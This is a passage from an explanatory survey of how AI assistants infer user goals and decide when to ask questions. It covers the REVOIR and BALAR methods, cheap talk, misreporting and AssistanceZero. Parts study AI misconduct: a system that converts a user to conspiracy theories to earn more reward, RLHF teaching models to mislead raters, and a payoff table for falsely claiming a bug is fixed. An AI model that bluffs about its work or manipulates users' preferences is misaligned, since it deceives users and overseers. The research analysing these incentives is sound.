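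Much of this improvement came from how REVOIR represented the user's preferences. The version in the table gives each preference its own probability, so the milk preference can become nearly certain while the toast preference stays uncertain. Another version gives probabilities only to complete preference profiles. Without examples, that version satisfied 33% to 36% of preferences, no more than ReAct, although it used the same rule for deciding when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not report results for an information-gain version on ADAPT, so these results don't show how much the value-of-information rule contributed.

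### What one step of lookahead misses

REVOIR assumes it will act after the next answer, so it can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose Alice has a favourite filling and a favourite topping, with two equally likely options for each. A pie that matches both is worth 1, any other special pie is worth 0, and a plain pie is worth 0.6. Each question subtracts 0.05 from the total.

| Questions asked | Best special pie | Plain pie | Best result after costs |
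|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |

After one answer, the plain pie would still be the best choice, so a method that looks only one question ahead never asks. Two answers would raise the result from 0.6 to 0.9. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave better multi-step estimates to future work.

REVOIR also can't fully mix questions with physical actions. On ADAPT, it asks all its questions first and then carries out a plan for the whole breakfast, so it would miss the plan of making Alice's crust first and asking about the filling later.

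Finally, the users who answered the questions were all simulated. REVOIR kept most of its advantage when one simulated user sometimes dismissed its questions, but real users may also misunderstand a question, lose patience or change their minds. The penalties for asking were also simplified. On ADAPT, each question carried a penalty of only 0.0005, so that test provides little evidence about users who find questions annoying.

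### Other ways to choose questions

The methods in this table differ in what they try to maximise and in what makes them stop.

| Method | What it maximises | When it stops asking |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | Expected reward after an answer, minus costs | When acting is worth at least as much as asking |
| Dong and colleagues' method | Expected improvement in reward, minus a fixed cost per question | When no question is worth its cost |
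| BALAR | Information about a list of hidden factors | When it is confident enough or runs out of rounds |
| Deng and colleagues' clarifier | In training, the rise in the probability of the true goal | When it predicts that a question won't help |

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same rule as REVOIR, but without corrections. One of its tests mixes two guessing games. Identifying an animal is worth 1 and diagnosing a disease is worth 10, so the method asks more questions before making a diagnosis. The table compares the method, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the best of several simpler rules. The researchers chose the best rule and its settings separately for each cost, whereas their own method needed no tuning.

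| Cost per question | Dong and colleagues' method | Best simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The method did best when the penalty for asking a question was low or moderate. At the highest penalty, it did worse than never asking. With accurate probabilities this wouldn't happen on average, because the method asks only when it expects the answer's benefit to exceed the penalty. The model must have overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that its stated probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

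*BALAR* (Bayesian Agentic Loop for Active Reasoning; Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) chooses questions without any penalty for asking them. It is designed for problems such as finding the cause of a patient's headaches. Before the conversation, a language model lists factors that could affect the solution, such as whether the headaches are acute, chronic or episodic. It also writes a set of questions and labels each possible answer as likely, neutral or unlikely for each value of each factor. Ordinary code then turns the labels into probabilities, applies Bayes' rule and picks the question with the highest expected information gain. If answers to different questions are independent once the factors are known, this method gathers at least 63% of the information that the best fixed set of the same number of questions would provide.

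BALAR can also detect when its list of factors is inadequate. Suppose it needs to remove 3 more bits of uncertainty, its best question is expected to remove 0.2 bits, and it has 10 rounds left. Ten such questions would remove only 2 bits, so with its standard setting it adds a new factor and writes questions about it. This partly solves the problem of an answer missing from the original list.

On 140 medical cases, BALAR with Qwen2.5 32B gave the right diagnosis 73.6% of the time, compared with 83.6% when the same model saw all the patient's information. With a limit of ten questions, choosing questions by information gain gave 67.9% accuracy, letting the language model choose them gave 61.4%, and choosing them at random gave 52.1%. Without the ability to add factors, accuracy was 58.6%. The main results use settings that the researchers chose on the full test sets. When they chose settings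 on half the cases and tested on the other half, BALAR beat the strongest baseline in four of six comparisons.

Because BALAR seeks information about all its factors, it could ask about one that doesn't affect the diagnosis, the equivalent of asking about the lattice pattern on the pie. This would be more of a problem for a user who just wants a pie than in a medical test where the assistant can ask up to 25 questions without penalty.

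In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent handling retail and airline requests. They rewarded the model according to how much a question and its answer raised the log probability of the user's true goal. Asking nothing earned 0, and a distracting exchange could earn a negative reward. This reward measures progress towards the correct goal, whereas expected information gain counts any reduction in uncertainty. But calculating it requires knowing the true goal, so it is available only in training.

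Across five agents, the trained model raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking about 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate slightly, to 23.0%. When Deng and colleagues forced the trained model to ask more often in a separate test, success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell, possibly because the extra dialogue distracted the agent. An agent that handles long conversations badly can do worse after hearing more, even though the value of information is never negative in theory.

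### Do models that reason ask better questions?

An assistant could also decide when to ask without any of these methods, but more reasoning doesn't necessarily make it ask more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. It asked very few questions above the "low" level, and its answers improved only slightly and irregularly. The researchers think it used the extra reasoning to write a better answer, not to consider whether it had understood the question. In programming tasks, *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that reasoning could improve the code, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with reasoning than without. Nearly all the models tested asked fewer questions than the task required.

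Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, found a clear benefit from reasoning. Their models had up to 30 turns to identify one of 40 cities by asking yes-or-no questions. Without a list of the cities, Qwen3 8B won 8% of its games when it answered directly and 94% when it reasoned first. Its average information gain per question rose from 0.17 to 0.41 bits, still well below the 1 bit gained by a question that splits the remaining cities in half.

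These findings are compatible because the studies measure different abilities. The city game requires a question every turn, so it tests whether a model can choose a good one. The other two studies test whether a model asks at all when it could answer instead. Reasoning can help a model choose a better question without making it more likely to interrupt the user.

Models may also think of better questions than they ask. Pedrozo and colleagues extracted the questions that Qwen3 8B considered while reasoning, about ten per turn, and calculated how much information each would have gained. The model asked the best one only 19% of the time. But they compared the gains after the target's answer was known, so some of the "best" questions were lucky guesses. When the models could see the list of cities, the best candidate gained over 1 bit on average, while the expected gain from a yes-or-no question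 is at most 1 bit before it is answered. BALAR's medical test is better evidence, because its questions did better when a calculation chose among them than when the language model did.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often identify an ambiguous question but rarely asked for clarification. Claude models asked most often, but only for up to about 5% of ambiguous questions. Models asked even less when the prompt included supporting passages.

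*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reminder to ask helps a search agent. The benchmark has 211 web search tasks, with an average of about 2.2 ambiguities each. The agent received either a neutral prompt or one that warned of possible ambiguity and told it to ask when necessary.

| Model | Correct answers, neutral prompt | Correct answers, with reminder | Questions per task, neutral prompt | Questions per task, with reminder |
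|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% | 0.81 | 1.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 38.9% | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% | 14.6% | 0.07 | 0.42 |

With the neutral prompt, Qwen3.6-Max asked only about one question per 14 tasks, but almost 95% of its questions were good. Its main problem was deciding when to ask. The reminder made all four models ask more. Gemini's accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, while Claude asked nearly twice as many questions without getting more answers right. Tao and colleagues also found that agents often kept searching when they should have asked, and that this often led to worse results than guessing.

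## When messages are mistaken or strategic

The robot's question about Alice's pie was worth asking because her answer was always right, but real answers are less reliable. Alice may type the wrong word or reply without thinking, the robot may misjudge how she chooses her words, or she may have a reason to misreport what she wants. The robot's own messages can also change what she wants. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a robot that discounts Alice's words to allow for errors gives her a reason to exaggerate.

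### Slips, false beliefs and careless answers

Suppose again that the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that Alice wants cherry and a 30% chance that she wants apple. It asks, and she says "apple". If she names the wrong pie with probability ε, whichever one she wants, Bayes' rule gives

P(apple | "apple") = 0.3(1 − ε) / (0.3(1 − ε) + 0.7ε).

The table shows how the error rate affects this belief and the value of asking. As before, the right pie is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.

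| Error rate, ε | Belief in apple after "apple" | Value of the question, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.30 |
| 5% | 89% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 79% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 63% | 0.10 |
| 30% | 50% | 0 |

If asking lowers the payoff by 0.1, it is worthwhile only when Alice is wrong less than 20% of the time. If she is wrong 30% of the time, her answer is no more reliable than the robot's first guess.

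A robot that underestimates the error rate becomes overconfident. If it assumes 1% when the true rate is 20%, it will be 98% sure of apple after an answer that is right only 63% of the time. If it assumes she never makes mistakes, the probability of cherry falls to zero, and nothing she says later can raise it.

Asking again helps if the errors are independent slips. With a 20% error rate, a second "apple" raises the probability that Alice wants an apple from 63% to 87%, and a third raises it to 96%. But suppose Alice says "apple" because she wrongly believes that there are no cherries left. She will give the same answer every time, so repeating the question adds nothing. A robot that assumes independent errors will still become 96% sure after three answers. It would do better to tell her that there are cherries. A request depends on the speaker's beliefs as well as her goal, so a robot whose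 model of her leaves out her beliefs can mistake a false belief for a preference.

A careless reply such as "just go with your best guess" does less harm. If Alice is equally likely to say this whichever pie she wants, its probability cancels out of Bayes' rule and the robot's belief doesn't change, so the question only wastes some time. If 20% of questions get such a reply, the average value of asking falls from 0.3 to 0.24, still well above the 0.1 penalty for asking.

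Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR, their method for deciding when to ask, with a simulated user who gave replies of this kind 20% of the time. REVOIR's model of the user did not include this behaviour. When the assistant's first answer was final, REVOIR still scored highest with both Llama models. When the user could correct the answer, REVOIR with the smaller model scored within 0.004 of the information-gain version while asking about half as many questions. With the larger model, it scored highest and needed the fewest questions and corrections.

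The researchers then raised the rate of careless replies to between 30% and 90%, using only the smaller model. The scores of the ReAct prompting methods fell visibly, while those of REVOIR and the information-gain version did not. However, the scores don't depend on the length of the conversation, so they don't reflect the time wasted on unanswered questions. The simulated user also never gave false answers, which would have moved the assistant's belief towards the wrong goal.

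Users can also be wrong to accept an answer. In the comparison with human judges described earlier, people accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. The researchers attribute six of the simulator's stricter decisions to answers that looked satisfactory but conflicted with the meaning the user was supposed to have in mind. So when a real user doesn't object, that is weaker evidence of success than when a simulated user doesn't.

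### Misjudging how the speaker chooses words

Even a careful, truthful message can mislead an assistant that has the wrong model of the speaker. In the earlier example with three objects, a pragmatic assistant that hears "blue" gives the blue square a probability of 0.6, because someone who wanted the blue circle would often have said "circle". But if the user picks a true word at random, the correct probability is 0.5.

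This mistake can change what the assistant does. Suppose the user wants the blue circle with probability 40%, the blue square with probability 30%, and the green square with probability 30%. If the user says "blue", a literal listener picks the circle and a pragmatic listener picks the blue square. The table shows how often each listener finds the right object, assuming a listener who finds two objects equally likely picks one at random.

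| | Literal speaker (says any true word) | Pedagogic speaker (chooses words to inform a literal listener) |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Pragmatic listener | 65.0% | 76.7% |

A listener can have the wrong model of the speaker in two ways. Treating a literal speaker as pedagogic gives 65.0%, while treating a pedagogic speaker as literal gives 72.5%. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the literal listener's mistake is never the worse one in any game with a shared reward. Their proof compares the cells of the table in turn:

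- The pragmatic listener is the best response to the pedagogic speaker, so 76.7% must be at least as high as 72.5%.
- The pedagogic speaker does at least as well with the literal listener as the literal speaker does, so 72.5% must be at least as high as 70.0%.
- The literal listener is the best response to the literal speaker, so 70.0% must be at least as high as 65.0%.

The proof doesn't require the human to teach perfectly. She only has to do no worse than she would by ignoring the listener.

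Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids of coloured tiles. The goal was worth 10 points, and each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. These participants tended to visit more of the safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles. The researchers gave the recorded moves to a literal robot and a pragmatic robot, which had to guess the reward function.

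As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. In simulations with perfectly modelled teachers, the pragmatic robot had done better.

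One reason is that people differ in how they teach. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the participants who were not teaching, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 30% of the teachers acted literally, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

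The researchers also gave the pragmatic robot a mixture of the two human models, which predicted people's moves much better but did not improve the robot's guesses about the reward. A model can gain accuracy by better predicting actions that already reveal the goal, while still getting the ambiguous ones wrong. In a small example from the paper, one model gives the observed actions four times the probability that another does, but gives the true goals a lower probability (12.5% against 14.8%).

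Milli and Dragan conclude that designers might do better to build simple robots that people find easy to teach. This is a reasonable default when nobody knows how users will behave, but the theorem doesn't show that literal listening is usually better. In the three-object example, the pragmatic listener does better on average if more than about 55% of speakers are pedagogic. The experiment also used movements on a grid, which people rarely use to communicate. Sumers and colleagues tested listeners with words instead, and the pragmatic ones did better than the literal ones.

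### When to depart from an order

An assistant that always obeys will carry out mistaken orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The human knows the reward and usually, but not always, gives good orders. The robot uses all her orders so far to estimate what she wants. Milli and colleagues prove that when each decision is independent of the next, the best such robot never earns less on average than one that always obeys. Always obeying is optimal only if the human never gives a bad order.

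For example, suppose Alice names the wrong pie 20% of the time. She has ordered cherry on nine evenings, and on the tenth she orders apple. If her preference never changes and both pies were equally likely at first, the odds are now 4⁸ (65,536) to 1 that she wants cherry, so the robot should ignore the order.

That conclusion depends heavily on assuming that her preference never changes. Suppose the robot is sure that she usually wants cherry but allows for some chance that tonight is different. Obeying her is then better once that chance exceeds 20%, the rate at which she makes mistakes. A robot that leaves out this possibility will keep baking cherry pies even when she asks for a different kind.

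Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations where the robot's model left out some features the human cared about. The robot then disobeyed too often and could earn less reward than a robot that always obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still earned more than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot a model with too many features rather than too few.

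They also recommend a simpler way to estimate what the human wants, which is to pick the goal under which her orders are most likely. The optimal robot instead combines her orders with a prior, so a wrong assumption about her error rate can change its decisions. The simpler robot's decisions don't depend on the error rate it assumes, provided that her errors follow the assumed pattern. It also follows her first order whenever at least one goal in its model would make that order the best choice.

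This gives the robot a way to check its model. It can obey the first ten orders and, for each one, work out what it would have done if it had seen only that order. If the model is good, the robot would nearly always have done what she said. If it would often have done something else, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check raised the reward of robots with missing features and did not make the others do worse.

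The robots in this study could not ask questions. When Alice orders apple, an assistant that can talk can also ask whether she really wants a change from cherry. Overriding her without asking makes sense only if asking would be too much trouble or there is no time to ask.

### Why a user who shares the reward might exaggerate

Alice's mistakes so far were accidental. If she and the robot share a reward and follow an optimal policy pair, she has no reason to mislead the robot. They already earn the highest reward available, so she can't raise it by changing what she says.

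The human may have a reason to misstate her preference if the robot responds badly. Suppose she wants 80 grams of sugar in her pie. The robot expects people to want 50 and, to allow for errors, moves only halfway from there towards whatever amount she names. If she says 80, it uses 65, so she has to say 110 to get 80. Giving a false number is sensible when the robot under-reacts, and both of them benefit from it.

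If the developers release a version of the robot that uses the amount she names, her habit of exaggerating will get her a pie with 110 grams of sugar. If they fit their human model to her past messages without knowing why she exaggerated, they may conclude that she likes very sweet pies. People may exaggerate less than this reasoning suggests, as participants in the mushroom study did.

### Several people with different preferences

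Exaggeration is harder to remove when an assistant serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to a robot that helps a group. The robot tries to maximise the group's total reward, but each person cares only about her own. The game is therefore no longer fully cooperative, and a person can benefit from misreporting even if the robot interprets every message correctly.

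Suppose the robot bakes one pie for Alice, who wants 80 grams of sugar, and Bob, who wants 50. Each loses reward in proportion to the square of the distance from their ideal amount, so the best compromise is the average, 65. If Bob tells the truth, Alice can get exactly what she wants by saying 110, because the average of 110 and 50 is 80. Bob can then respond by naming a lower amount. If the robot accepts any number from 0 to 120, they end up saying 120 and 0, and the robot uses 60. Neither can do better by changing only their own number. The robot has learned very little, since it would receive the same two messages from any pair in which one person wants more than 60 grams and the other wants less.

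With three people, the robot can sometimes prevent this by using the middle number instead of the average. Someone who wants more sugar than the middle amount can't raise that amount by exaggerating, because her number is already above it. But this works only when the options lie on a line and each person prefers amounts closer to her ideal.

When people can have any preferences, no satisfactory rule prevents them from ever gaining by acting strategically. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1978. Roughly, if nobody can ever gain by acting strategically under a rule, that rule must either allow only two outcomes, let one person choose, or pick at random among rules of these kinds.

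Fickinger and colleagues also show that misleading the robot can be easy. In one of their tests, two people demonstrated their preferences on a small grid, and the robot fitted a single reward function to both demonstrations. The second person did best by acting honestly when the two wanted similar things, but she did better by exaggerating her preferences when they conflicted with the first person's. In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove that a person can compute the best misleading demonstration in polynomial time, so computational difficulty offers little protection.

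Their proposed remedy relies on actions having consequences of their own. Suppose three people vote on a pie and the robot breaks ties at random. Alice values cherry at 0.5, apple at 0.4 and blueberry at 0.1. One of the other two people votes for apple and the other votes for blueberry.

| Alice's vote | Result | Value if voting is free | Value if she must also eat a pie of the kind she votes for |
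|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry (her favourite) | Three-way tie | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Apple | Apple wins | 0.40 | 0.80 |

If she only has to vote, she should vote dishonestly for apple. If she also has to eat what she votes for, she does better by voting honestly. In this three-person setting, that requirement reduces the share of possible preferences that can make a false vote worthwhile from 1/3 to 1/9. If people care enough about their own actions relative to the robot's, nobody has a reason to mislead it.

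Typed messages lack this protection because people can state a false preference as easily as a true one. A group can tell the assistant much more through conversation, but the information is less trustworthy when the members' interests conflict.

### A user whose interests differ from the assistant's

The same problem arises with a single user if the assistant serves someone else. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed how much a sender can communicate by cheap talk when she and the receiver want slightly different things.

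Suppose a company's AI assistant sets an employee's monthly budget for cloud computing. Her work could need any amount from $0 to $100, all equally likely, and only she knows how much. The company wants to grant exactly that amount, but she wants $10 more. If the assistant believed whatever figure she named, she would add $10. If it subtracted $10 to correct for this, she would add $20. Each further correction would lead her to add another $10, so the assistant can't trust exact figures.

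She can still send a vaguer message. Suppose she says "low" if she needs less than $30 and "high" otherwise, and the assistant grants the average need in each range, $15 or $65. An employee who needs exactly $30 would like $40, which is halfway between the two grants, so she doesn't mind which message she sends. Anyone who needs less prefers "low", and anyone who needs more prefers "high", so the assistant can believe either message.

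The number of believable messages depends on how far apart their interests are:

| Extra amount she wants | Most messages the assistant can believe |
|---|---|
| $1 | 7 |
| $5 | 3 |
| $10 | 2 |
| $25 or more | 1 (it learns nothing) |

A richer language doesn't help, because the limit comes from her incentives. In practice, the assistant could check her past spending, or the company could penalise false claims. Either would make her messages more than cheap talk.

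Fickinger and colleagues use Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real example of conflicting interests. In 2016, Tay learned from conversations on Twitter, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Its developers wanted it to talk like an ordinary person, while the pranksters wanted to be entertained. The pranksters had an unusually large effect because their messages were extreme and numerous. A system that treats every message as an honest sample of how people talk has no defence against this.

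### Planning for the worst case

One response to unreliable assumptions about users is to prepare for the worst-case user. *Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) does this for Twenty Questions by assuming that an opponent picks the hidden item to maximize the number of questions needed. The opponent can choose any item but has to answer truthfully.

The best defence is to be unpredictable. Suppose there are three possible items, and each of three questions singles out a different one. A questioner who always starts with the same question will need two questions if the opponent picks one of the other items. If she chooses her first question at random, she has a one-in-three chance of finding the item immediately, so she needs 5/3 questions on average (about 1.67), whichever item the opponent picks.

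For larger games, Cui and colleagues have a language model propose three questions at a time and predict how each would divide the remaining items. Their program searches three questions ahead, finds an approximately optimal random strategy and draws the next question from it. They compared this with Uncertainty of Thought, a method that searches equally far ahead but assumes that all items are equally likely and maximises information gain. The table shows how many questions each method, using GPT-4.1, needed for its hardest item.

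| Task | Possible items | Game of Thought | Uncertainty of Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common things | 136 | 10.2 | 11 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 25 | 7.4 | 9 |
| Diseases | 100 | 12.2 | 13 |
| Car faults | 59 | 7.9 | 9 |

Game of Thought's advantage was larger when some items were more urgent than others. The researchers multiplied the number of questions by a severity score from 1 to 10, so that slow diagnosis of a dangerous disease counted for more. The worst result for diseases on this weighted measure was 78.3 with Game of Thought and 110.0 with Uncertainty of Thought.

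This protection can waste questions if the assistant already knows what users usually want. In the three-item game, suppose that 90% of users have the first item in mind. Asking about it first takes 1.1 questions on average, whereas the random strategy takes 1.67. Cui and colleagues measured this effect for diseases, using 50 different distributions and another language model. On average, Game of Thought needed about as many questions as Uncertainty of Thought, despite its extra protection. But a questioner who knew the true distribution needed clearly fewer than either.

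The guarantee against an adversary also holds only if the adversary's answers are true. Both methods cross off every item that conflicts with an answer, so one false answer permanently removes the true item. The questioner will then end up certain of the wrong item, like the robot that assumed Alice never made mistakes. Game of Thought is useful when the assistant doesn't know which goals are common, but not when users lie or make mistakes.

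### When the assistant changes what the user wants

An assistant that talks to people can change their preferences as well as learn them. In a standard assistance game, θ never changes, so the assistant can't gain by altering it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the assistant's actions change θ, which here includes anything that affects how a person evaluates an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.

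In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially hates the idea and values the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Its best policy is therefore to convert him if it plans over three or more steps.

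Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the new preferences allow a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change the person's preferences, because any initial loss is limited while the gain keeps growing.

Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but it doesn't reliably solve the problem because it can also make a system overlook later harm from its influence. A system that looks only one step ahead may recommend clickbait because people click on it, even though clickbait makes them trust later recommendations less.

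The designer therefore has to decide whether to go by the person's judgement before the change or after it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those she ends up with | Ignores any objections she had beforehand |
| Initial | Those she started with | Can lock in views that she would have outgrown |
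| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve them |
| Constrained real-time | Her current ones, if the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Her current ones, for the next step only | Misses long-term harm |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every set she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

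A system that serves a person's initial preferences can still change her as a side effect, even though it gains nothing from making her want something else. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

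The last objective in the table allows influence only if the person would prefer the result to inaction under every set of preferences they could have. This would permit tutoring that a student favours both before and after the lessons, but it blocks any help that she favours at one time and not the other.

The models of changing goals described earlier fit into this table. Ma and colleagues' open-universe game uses the real-time objective, and Saracay and colleagues' fixed target item is a privileged objective. Rewarding only the user's final intent is the final objective, so the assistant can persuade her to want whatever it has already done.

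Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics alone can't determine the right objective. The numbers in Bob's example could also describe someone who dislikes a new activity at first and later values it, and in that case many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of how to do it. This is some reason to expect acceptable compromises, but an AI, unlike a friend, could talk to millions of people and learn from those conversations which words make people easiest to satisfy.

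Current training methods may already reward some influence on raters. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to the final objective, because raters judge a response after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have affected them. Emmons and colleagues cite two 2024 experiments, by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, in which optimising for human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

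The earlier user studies of clarifying questions and sweater shopping suggest that ordinary messages can affect what people accept or say they want. But neither study trained an assistant to maximise satisfaction over many conversations, the setting where Carroll and colleagues' theorem predicts the strongest incentive to change people.

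## Training language-model assistants by assistance games

Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant for their Minecraft game with a method they call AssistanceZero. The two players can watch each other build but cannot chat. The study shows how an assistant can learn to help when there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but the evidence on conversation comes from other work.

### How AssistanceZero works

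Only the human sees the blueprint of the house. Each block that either player correctly places or removes adds 1 to their shared reward, and each mistake subtracts 1. If the assistant thinks there is a probability p that a block belongs in some spot, its expected reward for placing it there is 2p − 1. This is positive only when p is above 1/2, which helps explain why the PPO-trained assistant described earlier placed so few blocks.

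AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- for each location in the world, a probability for each of the ten types of block (including air) that the goal might have there;
- a probability for each action the human could take next.

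The third output is the assistant's belief about the goal. It contains 11,000 probabilities, ten for each of 1,100 locations, instead of one for every possible house. This is enough to estimate the next reward, because whether a block is correct depends only on its own location. But these probabilities can't represent that two blocks belong together. If the walls are either all brick or all wood, with equal probability, each location is assigned 50% brick and 50% wood. The network has to make up for this by changing its predictions for the whole wall after the human places one brick.

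The assistant chooses an action by running a tree search, which simulates many ways the game might continue. At each simulated step, the search picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, and draws a human action from the fourth output. It then computes the resulting state and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted blocks. When it reaches a situation it hasn't explored, it uses the second output to estimate the remaining reward. The network updates its predictions after each simulated human action, so the search can account for the assistant knowing more later. The QMDP approximation, by contrast, assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after one step.

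During training, the assistant plays many games with a simulated human. The network learns to choose the actions that the search selected, and to predict the rewards, houses and human actions that occurred. With one simulated human, the trained assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158. The best version of PPO built 7%. After training, AssistanceZero did equally well without the search.

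In some versions of PPO, the assistant received reward only for the correct blocks it placed itself, which made training easier. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

### Choosing a simulated human

An assistant can learn only from the kind of human it trains with, so the researchers compared eight human models. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced player acted as the assistant. They measured how well each model predicted people's actions and how quickly each model built a house alone. The table shows four of the models.

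| Human model | Prediction error (lower is better) | House finished after 5 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning with tree search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation of people | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation plus planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The models that only maximised reward built far faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. The imitation model predicted actions well, but its small errors added up, so it built more slowly than people. The fourth model plans with tree search while staying close to what people tend to do, and it matched people's speed without losing much accuracy. Assistants trained with this kind of model also did best overall when tested with other simulated humans, so the researchers used the fourth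 model for their main comparison.

### Results with simulated and real people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two methods based on how developers train language models. The pretrained assistant learned to predict human actions from 10,000 simulated building sessions without seeing the goals. The imitation assistant started from this model and learned to copy the expert player who had helped in the recorded sessions.

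| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Human building actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Pretrained | 2% | 240 |
| Imitation | 3% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated human about 65 actions, while the other methods saved about five.

Sixteen people then built the same house alone, with each of two AI assistants, and with a human expert, in varying order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the imitation assistant at 1.7 and the expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones.

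These results favour the assistance game over imitation, but the imitation assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy. The study can't show whether assistance games produce better assistants than RLHF does, because the researchers did not test full RLHF. They argue that raters would find it hard to compare single actions in Minecraft, since more than half of an assistant's actions are just movements.

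### A recipe for chat

Laidlaw and colleagues end their paper with a proposal for training chatbots in the same way:

- The players' actions are chat messages, and the state is the conversation so far.
- The goal is a written description of a task, taken from a large collection. The assistant doesn't see it.
- A language model plays the human with that task, possibly after further training on real conversations.
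- When the human ends the conversation, another language model reads the task description and judges whether the assistant has completed the task.

For programming, the goal could instead be a set of tests that the finished code has to pass.

The assistant in this game would have a reason to ask questions, because the reward depends on the whole conversation and the opening message may leave out much of the task. The researchers also expect the assistant to have less incentive to deceive than in RLHF, because the judge would still give it a low reward if it fooled the simulated human into thinking that the task was done.

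### Does the recipe remove the incentive to deceive?

In the formal game, the reward depends on the true goal, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling the human. The recipe replaces this reward with a judge's score, so the assistant can gain by fooling the judge. Suppose an assistant can fix 60% of the bugs users bring to it. When it fails, it can admit it or falsely claim the bug is fixed. A user believes the false claim 80% of the time, but a judge who sees the task and the code believes it 10% of the time.

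| Source of the reward | Average reward if it admits failure | Average reward if it bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| The user's approval | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| A judge fooled 10% of the time | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| A judge who is never fooled | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A judge fooled 10% of the time, who gives 0.2 for admitting failure | 0.68 | 0.64 |

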